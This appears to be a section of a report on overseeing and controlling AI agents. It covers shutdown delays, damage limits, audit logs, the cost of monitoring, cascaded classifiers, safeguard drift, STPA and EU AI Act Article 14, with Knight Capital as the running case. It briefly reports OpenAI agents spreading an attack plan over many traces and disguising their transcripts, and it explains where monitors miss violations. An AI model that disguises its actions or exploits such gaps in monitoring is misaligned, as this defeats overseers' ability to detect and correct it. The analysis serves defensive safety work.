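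Even a reliable off switch can be used too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical AI company based on public documents. One of the monitoring delays they question is 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions. They also point out that a company's own approval process can delay a shutdown after someone has correctly recognized the need for it. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done to the outside world. Knight still held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion when it stopped its router.

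### Limits on speed and permissions

Knight's account for unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The firm's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the router almost at once, though it might have been too strict for normal business. A $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, and if losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost roughly $14 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, so the company knew how to build such a control.

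*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that constraints work only for failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring is needed for the rest. This is true of many constraints, such as a ban on a particular command. But a limit on total losses, deletions or emails per hour works without anyone predicting why the system will go wrong, because the person setting it only has to know how much damage is tolerable.

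Permission requests are a weaker limit. Huang points out that a user might approve 47 reasonable steps in a row without approving the result. He cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task to an agent only if the outcome can be checked automatically. This rule would suit a database migration, where a program can compare the data before and after. But it would rule out much of what people want agents for, such as drafting a report or planning a trip, so companies are more likely to combine it with caps on the damage an agent can do.

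### Records that join the actions of many agents

OpenAI's agents spread their plan to attack Hugging Face over hundreds of traces. To reconstruct such a plan, an investigator needs to know which message led to which action. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that would list the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. To link activity across agents, each record would also need an identifier for the overall task, the sender of any message the agent acted on, and a reliable timestamp.

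A system can record everything and still be hard to investigate. *Unsafe at any AUC* distinguishes transparency, which may mean only publishing information, from traceability, which connects a system's behaviour to the decisions and requirements behind it. A log might show that an agent had permission to access the internet, but to prevent a similar incident, investigators also need to know who granted the permission, for what purpose, and whether anyone reviewed it afterwards. The paper warns that large numbers of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none.

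### The costs of monitoring

According to Srikumar and Nguyen, it would be impractical for a bank to store and process records of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. Processing is probably the larger problem. Suppose a bank runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, each with 100 model calls, and each call produces 100 kilobytes of records. That adds up to 100 gigabytes a day, or 36.5 terabytes a year. Storing a year's records would cost about $730 a month at a monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Having another model read all the records would take around 25 billion tokens a day, which would cost $25,000 a day at $1 per million tokens. Many companies can therefore afford to keep full records for investigations, but they have to choose which records to examine as they arrive.

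Srikumar and Nguyen suggest monitoring each agent according to the harm it could do, so that one checking loan applications gets far more attention than one summarising meetings. They also cite Anthropic's classifiers, models that check other models' outputs for violations of Anthropic's rules. They report that Anthropic cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1% by running a small check on everything and a larger one only on what the small check flags. These figures are plausible. If the small check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of traffic for a check that would add 23% if run on everything, the total is just under 1%. But violations the small check misses never reach the larger one, so if it misses a tenth of them, the two together can catch at most 90%. Detecting known kinds of violation, as these classifiers do, is also easier than noticing a fault nobody has thought of.

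People have to review whatever the automatic checks flag. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres suffer from burnout, although burnout has many causes and the figure doesn't measure how many real alerts staff miss. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) gives more direct figures. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but also had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false.

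Dietterich thinks an organisation could handle this error rate if staff checked every alarm carefully, which would have meant checking about 180 alarms per event. He contrasts this with face recognition in American police body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check whether an alarm is false, so an error rate that a team with more time could tolerate can be dangerous for the officer.

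Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, as it did for Anthropic's engineers. A bank's logs would include identity documents and credit histories. Srikumar and Nguyen want the shared format to specify from the start who may read a record and how long a company may keep it. A company can also ask users to report bad answers, or use programs that count problems without showing anyone the text. However, users report only the faults they notice, and automatic counts miss any problem the program wasn't written to detect.

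### Safeguards that cause failures

Every safeguard adds a new part to the system, and that part can fail. Cloudflare's plan to prevent further outages included replacing risky manual work with automated steps. One of these steps removed customers' internet addresses from its service on request, and Cloudflare (2026) identifies this automation as the configuration that broke in the outage of 20 February. The company was right to want to replace the manual process, but it introduced a new fault in doing so.

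AI tools used to find hazards can also introduce them. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends overlapping checks but warns that redundancy creates new coordination problems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied a safety analysis to AI-assisted safety analysis tools. The hazards it found included an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the result. An engineer who trusted such a report could miss a hazard that a manual analysis would have found.

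These cases do not show that safeguards are usually harmful, because companies write long reports when a safeguard causes an outage, but often nobody notices when one prevents an outage. They do suggest that a new safeguard, like any other change, needs a gradual release and a way to roll it back.

### Safety engineering applied to AI

Several researchers want AI companies to adopt methods from older hazardous industries. Dietterich draws three lessons from the high-reliability organisations discussed earlier. The first is that AI systems and the people around them should together form such an organisation. The second is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be made reliable, as with the police officer's camera. The third is that AI systems should monitor the human team for signs of overconfidence or complacency and be able to halt operations.

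The second lesson is the most useful because a company can apply it before it builds anything. The third seems risky because a model would have to detect hubris from indirect signs, and its false alarms would stop work that may not be safe to stop. Dietterich proposes these lessons in a short note and does not test them.

A more developed approach is STPA, a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's theory of control. Analysts describe who or what controls each process, then ask how each action could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, stopped too soon or continued too long. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies the method to AI and gives the five parts of a full description: the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances, and the hazard it leads to. For Knight, an analyst might have written that technicians remove the new code while flagged orders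 are still arriving, which leads to uncontrolled trading. To write this in advance, someone would have had to ask what the old code did with the flag.

Google has used STPA on ordinary software. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis took engineers a matter of weeks, and that the analyses together found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble. They do not say how many of these would have become outages, or whether the analysed systems later failed less often than others, so the findings, though useful to engineers, do not show that the method prevents accidents.

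Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a company whose own programmers use an AI coding agent. In the published safety frameworks of AI developers, they found someone with the authority to expand an agent's deployment but no one named as having the authority to reduce it. They also found rules for what agents may do, but no indication of who keeps those rules up to date. The researchers acknowledge that companies may well have such people and not mention them.

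Safeguards can weaken even while everyone does their job. Staff add exceptions to an agent's permissions, delete alarms that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they weaken the safeguards. Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, so that one in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each safeguard drifts to missing 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through.

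Upgrading to a more capable model can have the same effect immediately, because engineers tuned the monitoring to the old model. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation along with its code, which makes them more likely to confirm that the code does what the agent intended than to judge it independently. Over time, the agent's work comes to make up much of the tests and examples that people use to judge its later work.

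These patterns are plausible, and a company could check for them by tracking how old its exceptions are and how much code each reviewer handles. But Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and did not confirm that any of the patterns occur in practice. Their method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. OpenAI's agents would violate that assumption, because they tried to make their transcripts look innocent.

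*Unsafe at any AUC* questions any method that a company adopts without changing who has power. Its central claim is that people usually knew of the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act, a view closer to Hopkins's than to Perrow's. Appointing a critic achieves little if managers can ignore the criticism, unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that a concern will be decisive. For example, OpenAI's testers could say that the GPT-4o update felt wrong, but nobody had agreed that this would stop the launch.

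The paper's best example of a prior agreement is the error budget, which many software companies use. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that allowance, the team delays new features until it is reliable again. Managers can override the rule, but they have to justify it. AI companies could set a similar budget for bad answers if they could measure how often those occur well enough. Falzone and Treynor Sloss caution that such budgets do not suit losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches.

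The paper takes its evidence from disasters, which is the reverse of the problem with the high-reliability studies. Many organisations that never had a disaster probably also ignored warnings and rushed their work, so the cases show that these habits can contribute to accidents, but not how often they do.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, override its output and stop it safely. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not general coding assistants. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws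 cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Huang objects that Article 14 does not specify whether people must oversee each operation or the outcome. A company might comply by having an employee approve every step of a process whose result nobody checks. But the Act covers uses as different as exam grading and border control, and a rule precise enough for one could be useless for another. The Act does require oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which gives a regulator some grounds to reject a purely formal arrangement.

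When Knight failed, it had been subject to the SEC's market access rule for more than a year. The rule requires American stockbrokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed preset financial limits, before they reach the market. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the company complied, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. After leftover test data cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, it had fixed the system concerned without asking whether others could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) settled the case, its first enforcement action under the rule, for $12 million, less than 3% of what Knight had lost in 45 minutes.
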